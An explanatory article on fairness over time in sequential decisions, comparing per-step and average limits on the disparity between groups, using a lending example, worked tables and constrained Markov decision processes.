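# Fairness over time in sequential decisions: limiting disparity at every step or on average

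## What does it mean to limit disparity in a series of decisions?

Long-term fairness is the study of how evenly institutions treat different groups, or different people, over a whole series of similar decisions, such as whom to lend to, hire or admit. Earlier work on fairness in machine learning mostly dealt with a single batch of decisions. A researcher applied a decision rule to a fixed set of past cases and measured how far apart the results for two groups were.

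Loans change the people who apply for them, so a single batch of decisions is a poor model of lending. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank whose borrowers' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) that a loan can also pay for training that leads to a raise, or become a burdensome debt. The same person may later apply again, so the lender faces a population that its earlier decisions helped to form. Limiting the disparity between groups in such a series requires choosing both the size of the limit and the period it covers.

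### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender decides on a batch of loan applications every month for a year. The applicants belong to group A or group B, which might be men and women or residents of two districts. Each month is one *step*, numbered t = 1 to T, with T = 12. The *trajectory* is everything that happens over the year: who applies and with what credit record, whom the lender approves, and who repays.

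The lender's *policy* is its rule for choosing in each situation. A simple policy is to approve everyone whose credit score reaches a cut-off. Liu and colleagues let their bank set a separate cut-off for each group, but warn that this may face legal challenges. A policy can also involve chance, for instance by approving a certain type of application seven times out of ten. If the lender keeps one policy all year, its treatment of the groups can still differ between March and June, because different people apply and because the March loans have changed the finances of some June applicants.

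The *disparity* at step t, written d_t, is what group A receives at that step minus what group B receives. Suppose that in January the lender approves 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so d_1 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of A. If the rates in February are 50% and 55%, then d_2 = −0.05, which is negative because B had the higher rate.

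The *limit*, written κ (kappa), is the largest disparity that the rule allows. With κ = 0.10, the disparity in January exceeds the limit, while February's is within it. In *Long-term Fairness For Real-time Decision Making*, Du, Muthirayan and colleagues (2024) call a limit of zero very restrictive and sometimes infeasible, and they observe that most step-by-step methods allow some margin. Their κ applies to the square of the disparity, so a disparity of 0.10 corresponds to κ = 0.01 in their formulas.

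### Which gap to measure

The January figures compare approval rates among all applicants. Requiring these rates to be equal is called *demographic parity*. Another common measure, *equality of opportunity*, compares approval rates only among qualified applicants, which in lending means those who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this measure with the idea that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting them. The measure does not require equal approval rates among applicants who would default.

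The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same month. Suppose that 125 of January's applicants from group A and 50 of those from group B would repay.

| January | Group A | Group B | d_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 | |
| Approved | 120 | 45 | |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% | 0.15 |
| Applicants who would repay | 125 | 50 | |
| Approved among these | 100 | 40 | |
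| Approval rate among these | 80% | 80% | 0 |

By demographic parity the lender has gone over a limit of 0.10. By equality of opportunity there is no disparity at all.

Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. And where repayment rates differ between the groups, even a lender with perfect foresight would violate it. In January, such a lender would approve only the 125 applicants in one group and the 50 in the other who would repay, which gives approval rates of 62.5% and 50% and a disparity of 0.125. This lender always satisfies equality of opportunity, because it approves every qualified applicant in both groups.

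Demographic parity and equality of opportunity also differ in which refusals they count as a harm. In their work on delayed costs, Valdrighi and colleagues assign each applicant a cost and compare the average cost in the two groups. If every refusal carries the same cost, equal averages amount to demographic parity. If only the refusal of someone who would have repaid carries a cost, the result is a variant of equality of opportunity that averages over the whole group instead of only its qualified members. In January, for example, the lender wrongly refused 25 of 200 applicants from A (12.5%) and 10 of 100 from B (10%), so this measure gives a small gap where the table shows none.

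Equality of opportunity is also much harder to observe. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, a problem called selective labels. The applicants it knows to be good payers all received loans, so if it counts only them, the approval rate is 100% in each group and the gap is zero whatever the lender does. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). They propose predicting how the refused applicants would have behaved and allowing for the error in those predictions. They show that, for some measures, the true gap is sure to stay within the limit if the estimated gap and the prediction error are each at most half the limit. Equality of opportunity requires tighter margins. Demographic parity doesn't have the selective labels problem, since the lender can count its own approvals.

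Disparity can also be a difference in benefit between two individuals rather than two groups, such as two shopkeepers who each draw on a credit line. If the lender extends £3,000 to one and £2,000 to the other in a given month, then d_t is £1,000, and κ is also a sum of money. *SCALES* (Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh, 2022), a framework for writing fairness principles in mathematical form, gives every person affected a separate reward so that such comparisons are possible. One of the principles it covers compares what people receive in proportion to what they have contributed, so by that standard a difference in the raw amounts is not always a disparity.

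### Markov decision processes and their constraints

The usual mathematical model for a series of decisions is the *Markov decision process*, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. In the loan example of *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), the state is the applicants' credit scores, the actions are approval and rejection, and the reward is the bank's profit. The word "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action.

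*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) develops a lending model of this kind in detail. It describes each applicant by two numbers, which together give the bank's estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. A repaid loan adds one to the first number and a default adds one to the second. A refusal gives the bank no new information, but the model lets it raise the second number by some amount because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to pay in future. Liu and colleagues had assumed in their main model that a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score. These assumptions matter because they determine how much a disparity in one month carries over into the next.

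Wen and colleagues also measure the bank's reward and the applicant's benefit separately. The bank's reward is its expected profit less a penalty for risk, and the applicant's benefit is whether the bank offers a loan. The policy maximises the bank's reward, while the fairness requirement applies to the applicants' benefits. If the model included only the bank's reward, it would have no measure of how either group fares.

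In an ordinary Markov decision process the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward, whatever disparity comes with it. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more costs and sets a limit on each. The standard textbook is by Eitan Altman, and its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as the case of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In its simplest form the problem is to choose the policy that will

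maximise E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T] ≤ b.

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the cost at step t, and b is the budget for the whole trajectory. E is the expected value, the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. Many authors also discount, so later steps count for less in the sums.

Balakrishnan and colleagues show that a range of fairness principles can be written in this form. For the lender, the cost at each step can be the size of that month's disparity, provided that the state describes the whole pool of applicants, not just one applicant. A limit of 0.10 on the average monthly disparity over twelve months then becomes a total budget of 1.2 for the year.

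This standard constraint limits the total disparity but sets no separate limit for any single step. With a budget of 1.2, the lender can have a gap of 0.10 in every month, or a gap of 0.60 in both January and February and no gap for the rest of the year. Because the constraint applies to the expected total, the actual total in one year may also exceed the budget if the totals in other possible years are far enough below it. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to this feature where safety or resources are at stake, because a car with enough fuel on average can still run out on a particular trip.

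For some costs, a limit on the total is right. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with a limit on its expected carbon dioxide emissions, and it makes little difference to the climate when during the journey the vehicle emits them. But a speed limit applies at every moment, and a driver who does 90 in a 50 zone has broken it, however slowly he drives afterwards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several constraints that must hold at every step, as well as the one on the expected total. They say the limit on the expected total is among the most popular because cost and reward then have the same structure, so an algorithm can add them together with a suitable weight. That is a good reason for an engineer to prefer it, but it doesn't help decide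 whether disparity between people should be limited in total, like emissions, or at every step, like speed.

### Each month, or over the year?

Fairness researchers have built models of both kinds. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require demographic parity or equality of opportunity at each time step. Wen and colleagues compare the benefits that the two groups accumulate over the whole trajectory, giving later steps less weight, and keep the difference within a tolerance. Papers use the term "long-term fairness" for both kinds. Du and colleagues reserve it for a requirement on the whole period and call the step-by-step version "instantaneous", while *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* limits disparity at every step. Plainer terms are a *per-step limit*, which keeps the gap within κ each month, and an *average limit*,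 which keeps only the year's average within κ.

A simulation in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) illustrates why it matters whether disparity is limited at every step or on average. It uses American credit-score data to test lending policies that aim for equality of opportunity in the long run. The two groups' chances of getting a loan and of repaying it end up close together, but they are far apart during the first 20 steps, and the paper warns of short-term unfairness and its effect on public trust. For a lender that decides once a month, 20 steps are more than a year and a half. A supervisor who checked the lender every month could object from the start, while one who looked only at the policy's long-run outcome might find nothing wrong. The lender therefore needs to know, before it chooses a policy, whether the disparity must stay within κ each month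 or only on average over the year.

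## What do a per-step limit and an average limit each require?

A lender records its disparity each month for five months, as d_1 to d_5. A per-step limit compares each month's disparity with κ, while an average limit compares the five-month average with κ. The average limit has two forms, because some months may favour group A and others group B.

The *per-step limit* requires the size of the disparity to be at most κ in every month. This is the same as requiring it of the worst month:

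max |d_t| ≤ κ.

The vertical bars mark the absolute value, the size of a number without its sign. A 12-point gap therefore counts the same whether it favours A or B.

The *absolute average* is the mean of these sizes, and the corresponding limit is

(|d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_T|) / T ≤ κ.

The *signed average* keeps the plus and minus signs while adding, and ignores the sign only of the final result:

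|d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T| / T ≤ κ.

A month that favours A can then offset a month that favours B. Since each d_t is what A receives minus what B receives, the signed average equals A's average over the period minus B's average. It takes no account of when either of them received anything. (With approval rates, it compares averages of monthly rates, which can differ from the pooled rates, a group's approvals over the year divided by its applications over the year.)

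*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two averages disagree. Two countries each receive 40,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. The signed average is zero for both plans, but the absolute average is 20,000 doses for the first and zero for the second. The paper suggests that equal monthly deliveries may seem fairer, particularly if earlier access to the vaccine means less illness.

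### How the three limits are related

If κ is the same throughout, the per-step limit is the strictest of the three and the limit on the signed average is the loosest. Any history that meets the per-step limit also meets the limit on the absolute average, and any history that meets the limit on the absolute average also meets the limit on the signed average:

max |d_t| ≤ κ  ⇒  mean |d_t| ≤ κ  ⇒  |mean d_t| ≤ κ.

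The proof takes two lines. If none of the T sizes is above κ, their sum is at most T × κ, so their mean is at most κ. And the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes,

|d_1 + … + d_T| ≤ |d_1| + … + |d_T|,

because adding numbers with opposite signs can only make the total smaller. Dividing both sides by T gives the second implication.

By the same argument, the signed and absolute averages have the same size if the disparity never changes direction, so a lender that favours A every month gains nothing from being measured by the signed average. The absolute average equals the largest monthly disparity only if the disparity is the same size every month.

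A similar result holds when people repeatedly divide the same items, as housemates do with chores. Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items*, call a division *envy-free* if nobody values another person's share above their own. They prove that if every round is envy-free, the whole sequence is too, as long as the value of several items is the sum of their values. The converse fails even with two people and one desirable item. If one person gets the item in the first round and the other gets it in the second, neither has reason to envy the other overall, but in each round the person without the item had reason to envy the person with it.

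For efficiency, the implication is reversed. A division is *Pareto-optimal* if no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Igarashi and colleagues show that a sequence that is Pareto-optimal as a whole is Pareto-optimal in every round, but that efficient rounds can add up to an inefficient sequence. In their example, one person values two items at 4 and 5, and the other values them at 3 and 9. If the first person takes both items for two rounds and the second takes both for the next two, their totals are 18 and 24. Each round is efficient, since any change to it would take something from the person who has everything. But if the first person takes the item worth 4 in all four rounds and the other item just once, the totals rise to 21 and 27. Checking one round at a time would miss this improvement, which is a reason to judge at least some things over the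 whole period.

### Three five-month histories

Three histories show why neither implication can be reversed. All figures are in percentage points, and κ is 10 points.

| History | Monthly disparities | Largest size | Absolute average | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 2, 2, 2, 2, 30 | 30 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Alternating | 30, −30, 30, −30, 0 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Persistent | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

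The *spike* history meets both average limits but breaks the per-step limit. Every month favours A, so no disparities cancel. The first four months are each 8 points below the limit, and this total of 32 points more than offsets the last month's excess of 20. A lender has a motive to concentrate disparity in this way if equal treatment costs it more in some months than in others.

Engineers also see this effect in problems unrelated to fairness. In *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (2018), Yuan and Lamperski consider methods that choose an action at each step and must keep some quantity at or below zero. Earlier work had limited only the sum of that quantity over all steps, so negative values could cancel out violations. Yuan and Lamperski replace every negative value with zero before adding. For the lender, this means adding up only the points above the limit. The spike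 history then has a total excess of 20 points, and any history has a total of zero only if every month is within the limit. They also square each excess, so that one large breach counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A single excess of 20 points contributes 400, while four excesses of 5 points contribute 100 in total.

The *alternating* history meets only the limit on the signed average. In four of the five months, one group's approval rate is 30 points below the other's, but the groups alternate in having the lower rate, so the differences sum to zero. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on who applies. If two shopkeepers from different groups use their credit lines every month, each has months with the higher approval rate. But if different people apply each month, someone from group B who was refused in January gains nothing from group B's higher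 approval rate in February.

In the *persistent* history, group B is 10 points behind every month, and the lender meets all three limits. If 100 people from group B apply each month, the group gets 10 fewer loans a month than it would at group A's approval rate, or 50 fewer over the five months. In the spike history it gets 38 fewer. Group B therefore loses more loans in the history that meets all three limits than in the one that does not. If κ were 8 points, the spike history would still meet both average limits, but the persistent history would fail all three.

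Du and colleagues point out that small disparities can add up in this way. If a lender is allowed the same gap in the same direction at every step, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. They therefore require the signed average to tend to zero over the long term, with no margin. The persistent history never meets that requirement, while the alternating history does if its pattern keeps repeating. The implications between the limits hold only when κ is the same in each. For example, if the margin is 10 points for single months and zero for the average, a lender can meet the monthly limit and still break the long-term one.

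### Per step and across the trajectory in SCALES

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared a per-step rule with an average rule in a simulation where a government decides how to subsidise people's healthcare. The subsidies benefit people but cost the government money. The sequential version has ten steps and two people, with a limit of 4 on the disparity between the two. *Fairness Per Time Step* applies the limit at each step, and *Fairness Across Trajectory* applies it to the average disparity over all ten steps.

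The study compares the disparity under three policies, one for each rule and one with no fairness constraint. Without a constraint, nothing limits the disparity. Under Fairness Per Time Step, it stays within 4 at every step. Under Fairness Across Trajectory, it exceeds 4 at some steps, but its average over the ten steps stays within 4. The two rules therefore lead to noticeably different policies in the same situation with the same limit.

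For this comparison, the study doesn't report what each policy cost the government, how much the two people gained from it, how many steps exceeded the limit, or the number of simulated runs. It shows that the two rules can produce different results, but not how often they do or how the stricter one affects spending and benefits. The benefits matter because a policy can reduce disparity by giving the better-off person less. In a single-decision version of the scenario, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that tightening the fairness constraint led to a policy that refused subsidies to everyone, which leaves no gap.

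The formula for Fairness Per Time Step has a flaw. It first finds the largest signed difference and only then takes the absolute value. With d_t as the first person's benefit minus the second's, it requires

|max d_t| ≤ κ, where the per-step limit should be max |d_t| ≤ κ.

If the disparities at two steps are 2 and −20 and the limit is 4, the formula is satisfied because the larger number is 2, even though the first person was 20 behind at the second step. A disparity in the first person's favour breaks the formula if it exceeds the limit at any step, but a disparity against that person breaks it only if it exceeds the limit at every step.

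With this formula, the per-step rule is no longer always stricter than the average rule. Under a limit of 4, the disparities 2 and −20 satisfy the per-step formula because the largest is 2, but they break the average rule because their signed average is −9, which has a magnitude above 4. Taking the absolute value at each step before finding the largest fixes this. Equivalently, the rule can require every d_t to lie between −κ and κ.

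The formula for Fairness Across Trajectory uses the signed average, so disparities of 20 and −20 cancel and satisfy any limit. This is the right measure if the purpose is for both people to receive similar totals by the end, but a rule meant to keep gaps small most of the time should average the absolute values instead. The name Fairness Across Trajectory fits both purposes, so a decision-maker who adopts such a rule should write out the formula.

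### Expected and realised disparity

The five-month histories list *realised disparities*, meaning those that have already occurred. A designer who chooses a policy in advance can use probabilities to calculate the *expected disparity* at each step, E[d_t], which is the average of the disparities that could occur at that step, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an office gives away one indivisible good each month by tossing a fair coin between two people, A and B, who want it equally. The disparity is +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins. Each month, the expected disparity before the toss (*ex ante*) is 0, but the realised disparity after it (*ex post*) is one whole good. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, use the case of two people and a single good to show that some envy after the fact is unavoidable.

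With a limit of half a good, the office meets all three limits in expectation. In the realised outcomes, it breaks the per-step limit every month, and the absolute average is always 1, however many months pass. The signed average depends on the tosses. After five months, the most even split possible is three goods to two, which gives a signed average of one-fifth of a good and happens in 62.5% of cases. The split is four to one in another 31.25% of cases, and one person wins all five goods in the remaining 6.25%. Over 100 months, a typical signed average is about a tenth of a good, because wins and losses increasingly balance out.

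The office could also toss the coin once and give the winner every good for the whole period. The expected disparity is still 0 each month, but one person ends up with everything. Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, use a rule of this kind to argue that fairness ex ante gives little control over what actually happens. They study goods that arrive one at a time, where no method can guarantee even approximate fairness in every possible outcome by the standards they consider. They therefore examine two requirements that are easier to meet. One is that the outcome should reach a given fairness score with high probability. The other is that the average score should be high, where the score is worked out separately for each outcome. Applied to a per-step limit, a high-probability requirement would be

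P(max |d_t| ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of a breach somewhere in the period, such as 5%.

The meaning of a limit depends on whether its formula takes the expected value before or after the absolute value or the maximum. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to place a shared facility, distinguishes the largest expected cost to any person from the expected value of the largest cost. The same distinction applies to steps. With monthly coin tosses, the largest expected disparity is 0, while the expected size of the largest disparity is 1. |E[d_t]| is never more than E|d_t|, so a policy that keeps the realised disparity within κ in every possible trajectory also keeps the expected disparity within κ. The coin toss shows that the converse is false.

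The stepwise constraints of Deng and colleagues require that, at each step, a randomly chosen member of either group has the same probability of approval, or nearly the same in the version that their algorithm solves. Suppose a lender meets this requirement exactly by giving each applicant an independent 50% chance of approval, and receives 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B each month. The groups' actual approval rates will still differ by chance, typically by about 6 points, and by more than 10 points in roughly one month in ten. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 70%. With 20 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, the typical gap is 19 points. A supervisor who looks only at the monthly figures could therefore conclude that a lender has repeatedly breached the limit, even though its policy gives both groups equal chances.

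SCALES uses the standard constraint, which limits the expected total, so a single run can exceed the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) instead require the total damage in a run to stay within a budget with probability one. One of their examples has two actions. Going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a budget of 4, the best policy goes left four times and then right. A policy with no memory that goes left with probability 0.8 each time causes 4 units of damage on average, so it meets an average limit of 4, but about a third of its runs exceed 4. To earn as much as possible without ever exceeding the budget, a policy has to keep track of the damage so far.

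Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) make the same objection about fairness in *Fairness Shields*. They note that existing methods guarantee fairness only on average over all possible runs, whereas Cano and colleagues require it in every run. In their example, a company in a bilingual country wants the numbers of speakers of the two languages on its customer service team to differ by no more than 10% of the team's size. A hiring policy that would produce balanced teams on average doesn't help the company if the team it ends up with speaks almost only one language.

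Their basic requirement applies to the result at the end of a period, while Deng and colleagues limit expected disparity at every step. Choosing between expected and realised disparity is therefore separate from choosing between a per-step limit and an average limit, and a fairness rule has to specify both. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a reason to care about realised disparity, using the example of an employer that has considered 1,000 candidates. A considerable gap between two groups' hiring rates is then a problem in itself, whatever the rates would have been after many more candidates. But the same work cautions against expecting equal rates after only a few decisions. An employer that considers one candidate at a time has no hiring rate for the other group at that step, so it can compare realised rates only by grouping decisions into longer periods.

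## How can the average stay within the limit while single steps exceed it?

An average limit restricts only the total disparity over a trajectory, and trajectories with very different monthly disparities can have the same total. A month above the limit can go undetected because other months are well below it, because a gap in the opposite direction cancels it, or because nobody calculates the average until the end of a period that the lender may never complete.

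### Quiet months leave room for a bad one

In the spike history (2, 2, 2, 2, 30), the last month's disparity is three times the limit κ of 10 points, but the five-month average is only 7.6 points because the first four months are each at 2.

The gap can also grow gradually. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender whose new scoring system starts with equal approval rates for two groups (demographic parity). One group has lower credit scores, and the lender approves more of its applications to narrow the difference. If these borrowers default more often, the group's average score falls. Rejected applicants may apply elsewhere, and the resulting credit checks lower their scores further. The system may then stop meeting demographic parity.

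Suppose the gap is zero in the first month and grows by 2 points every month. The average up to any month is then half the latest gap. The lender breaks the 10-point per-step limit in month 7, when the gap is 12 points, but the average doesn't exceed 10 points until month 12, when the gap is 22. A supervisor who follows the average would find out five months later than one who follows the monthly figures.

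Yuan and Lamperski's remedy, which counts only the excess above the limit, also appears in research on safety. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) apply it to every decision. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) applies it to whole runs, so an algorithm cannot make up for large early violations by being very cautious later. A lender, for example, could not offset a bad first year with a careful second one. But these measures still add the excesses together, and Zuo and colleagues allow some violations while their algorithm is learning.

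### Opposite disparities cancel

A lender can keep the signed average within the limit even if the gap is large every month, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the alternating history.

Du and colleagues found large hidden disparities of this kind in a test with a week of electricity data from California. Fourteen points on a simulated grid, which the researchers split at random into two groups, traded solar and wind power with each other. The disparity was the difference between the groups in the share of demand that this trading left unmet. The algorithm steered the sum of the signed disparities towards zero. During parts of the week the advantaged group kept changing, so the disparities alternated between positive and negative. Their sum grew only slowly, but single disparities were much larger than under a method that limited each one separately. The market model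 also includes a second, looser cap on single disparities to prevent very unfair outcomes that limiting the signed sum alone would permit.

When the limit on the signed average is zero, one large gap can require another in the opposite direction. If the lender favours A by 30 points in one month, it has to favour B by a total of 30 points over the remaining months, because equal treatment from then on would leave the average in A's favour.

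### The period may end early

Suppose the months of the spike history come in reverse order: 30, 2, 2, 2, 2. The five-month average is still 7.6 points, but the running average is 30, 16, 11.3, 9 and 7.6, which is above the limit for the first three months. If the lender withdraws the product after month 1, the final average is 30 points. For a customer who leaves after month 1, the average over their time with the lender is also 30 points, whatever the lender does later.

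Cano and colleagues criticize methods that guarantee fairness only in the long run because a short series of decisions may still be biased. But their own basic method penalizes bias only at the end of a series, with an infinite penalty if the series ends above the limit and none if it ends within it, regardless of bias along the way. They also offer versions that check at regular intervals, which suits, for example, a personnel department that must show a fair distribution of staff at set dates. Shorter intervals reduce the time a large gap can go unchecked, but the gap can still exceed the limit between checks.

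After a first month at 30 points, the lender can still meet the five-month limit if the gap averages at most 5 points over the other four months. Whether it can do so depends on who applies. In *Online Decision Making with Fairness over Time*, Chen, Günlük and colleagues (2026) call such an obligation a "fairness debt" and warn that it may become impossible to offset. They contrast it with an ordinary budget, where a firm that has spent too fast can often stop spending until it is back on schedule. A lender can't clear a fairness debt by doing nothing, so their method allows the total to miss its target by some amount. The bound on this amount grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the bound on the average excess halves when the run is four times as long and is weakest for runs that stop early.

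One remedy is to limit the average so far in every month, instead of only at the end. McMahan and Zhu study budgets that a running total must never exceed, and their methods can handle a different budget at each step. A single budget of 50 points would allow a first month at 30, but monthly budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points would not. The original history, with its spike in the last month, still stays within these budgets, because its running totals are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 38. Checking the average every month protects people if the lender stops early, but the lender can still stay well under the limit at first and then have a bad month at the end.

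### How large a breach can be

Under a limit of κ on the absolute average, the sizes of all T disparities add up to at most κT. One month can take up this whole amount if every other month has no gap at all. The only guarantee for any single month is therefore

|d_t| ≤ κT.

Over five months with κ = 10, a single gap can reach 50 points. Over twelve months the formula gives 120 points, but two approval rates can differ by at most 100. The lender could approve everyone from group A and nobody from group B in January, treat the groups equally for the rest of the year, and finish with an average gap of 8.3 points. Once the period is ten months or longer, a limit of 10 points on the average allows a gap of any size in a single month.

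The total also limits how many months can be bad. If m months each have a gap of at least c, together they contribute at least m × c to the total. So m × c can be at most κT, and the share of such months is

m / T ≤ κ / c.

By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, if the average gap is at most κ = 10 points, gaps of 30 points or more can occur in at most a third of the months, and gaps of 50 points or more in at most a fifth. These shares don't depend on the length of the trajectory, but the number of months does. Gaps of 30 points can occur in 4 months of a one-year trajectory and in 40 months of a ten-year one, so the limit protects any one month less when the trajectory is longer.

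The signed average provides neither guarantee. Monthly gaps can alternate between 100 and −100 points forever, and the average will be zero after every even number of months. Only the scale limits the size of a gap, to 100 points for approval rates. If the disparity is a sum of money, such as the difference between two credit lines, there may be no limit.

A decision-maker who wants to keep the gap within κ every month using only a limit on the average absolute gap has to set that limit at κ/T. The absolute gaps then add up to at most κ, so no single one can exceed it. For the lender with twelve months and κ = 10, the average could be no more than 0.83 points. This is far stricter than the per-step limit, which allows a gap of 10 points every month. The tightened average allows a 10-point gap in one month only if the other eleven have none. Tightening a limit on the signed average doesn't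 work, because large gaps that alternate in sign can still average zero.

### Why the most profitable policy has a spike

These bounds describe the worst case an average limit permits. A lender that maximises profit has a reason to come close to it, because equal treatment reduces its profit more in some months than in others. Du and colleagues give the example of a moment when all applicants from one group are qualified and none from the other are. To equalise approval rates, the lender must then approve people who won't repay or refuse people who will.

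Suppose that a disparity of d points in month t earns the lender

a_t · d − d²/2

more than equal treatment would, in thousands of pounds. The number a_t indicates how much the lender gains from treating the groups differently in that month. One more point of disparity adds about a_t − d, the *marginal gain*, which falls as the disparity grows. Without a limit, the lender stops where the marginal gain reaches zero, at d = a_t. Let a be (5, 5, 5, 5, 40), so that equal treatment is expensive only in month 5, and let κ be 10.

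| Rule | Monthly disparities | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5, 5, 5, 5, 40 | 12 | 850 |
| Average limit of 10 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 38 | 10 | 840 |
| Per-step limit of 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 6 | 400 |

The average limit reduces the gap in month 5 by only 2 points and lowers the lender's gain by just over 1%, while the per-step limit lowers the gain by more than half.

Under the average limit, the best gap for month 5 is 38 points. The policy in the last row averages 6 points, which leaves the lender 20 more points to use over the five months. Adding all of them to month 5 raises the gap there to 30 points and the total gain to 800. The lender can raise the month 5 gap further only by reducing the gaps in the quiet months. Moving one point from month 1 to month 5 loses 0.5 in month 1 and gains 9.5 in month 5, so the total gain rises by 9. The lender keeps moving points until one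 more point would add the same gain in every month. This happens at 3 points in each quiet month and 38 in month 5, where the marginal gains are 5 − 3 = 2 and 40 − 38 = 2.

This common value, written λ (lambda), acts as a penalty on disparity. The lender chooses as if it lost λ for each point, whichever month the point falls in, so its best disparity in month t is a_t − λ. Under the limit, these disparities must add up to 50. The five values of a_t add up to 60, so λ is 2.

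A per-step limit has a separate price for each month. In months 1 to 4 the price is zero, because the lender wants only 5 points and the limit allows 10. In month 5 it is about 30, which is what the lender would earn from an eleventh point. Deng and colleagues solve a problem of this form, with one fairness constraint for every step. Chen and colleagues limit only the average. In their method, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest reward after subtracting a "fairness price" for its effect on the long-run balance. If the future were fully known, the same price would apply at every step. Their algorithm does not know the future, so it adjusts the price as it goes.

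Because the same penalty applies to the gap in every month, the average limit also reduces the gap in the quiet months, from 5 points without any limit to 3. The lender reduces those gaps to keep a larger one in month 5, so a supervisor who sees four months at 3 points might mistake them for a sign of good conduct.

A profit-maximising policy tends to produce as much disparity as the limit allows. In the single-decision version of their healthcare simulation, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried a range of limits on how much a person's gender could affect their benefit. Under the best policy, gender's effect was typically very close to the limit, unless the limit was too loose to restrict the policy.

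The same thing happens when the average covers different situations instead of months. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) consider a planner who faces two equally likely situations and may break a safety rule in at most 5% of missions. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 in either situation. It never breaks the rule in the first but breaks it 10% of the time in the second. Postponing the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks the rule. If the limit applies to the average, the planner can use the cautious plan in both situations and earn 0.8, because the violation rate averages 5%. If the limit applies to each situation, the planner has to postpone in the second, and the average reward drops to 0.55.

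Bagci and colleagues also tested learning algorithms on five simulated scenarios. They found that an algorithm that restricts only the average can stay within the limit overall and still break the rules in one scenario almost four times as often as the limit allows. With five equally weighted scenarios, the bound κT allows at most five times the limit, so this result is fairly close to the worst case.

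### Does a per-step limit always cost more?

With the same κ, the best policy under a per-step limit never earns the decision-maker more than the best policy under an average limit, because every policy that meets the per-step limit also meets the average limit. This holds whatever the profits are and however people respond to the decisions.

The lender can gain the same amount under either limit. If a_t were 12 in every month, the lender would choose a gap of 10 points each month under both limits and gain 350. The per-step limit reduces the lender's gain more than the average limit does when the value of disparity differs between months.

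The argument compares the best possible policies, which an algorithm may not find. In tests by Bagci and colleagues, an algorithm that had to respect the limit in every scenario earned about as much as the best of five other constrained algorithms. The argument also requires the same κ for both rules. In one of their electricity simulations, Du and colleagues found slightly higher costs under the long-term rule than under the per-step rule, but their long-term rule had a target average of zero, while the per-step rule allowed a margin.

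Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, show that the price of fairness, meaning the benefit a decision-maker gives up to be fair, can be large in the short term even when the two groups are nearly identical. They also show that simple investment policies can make long-term disparities disappear with little loss of benefit. This supports the view that fairness over a long period can require giving up less. However, in their model the smaller loss comes from policies that make the disparity disappear, not from averaging a large gap with small ones.

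It is also unclear whether the two limits should have the same κ. Ten points on average and ten points in every month are different requirements, so a supervisor who switched from one to the other would have reason to change the number. The lender's five months show what happens if the comparison holds something other than κ equal.

| What is equal | Rule | Monthly disparities | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
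| Largest gap of 38 | Average limit of 10 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 38 | 840 |
| | Per-step limit of 38 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 38 | 848 |
| Largest gap of 10 | Absolute average limit of 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 350 |
| | Per-step limit of 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 400 |
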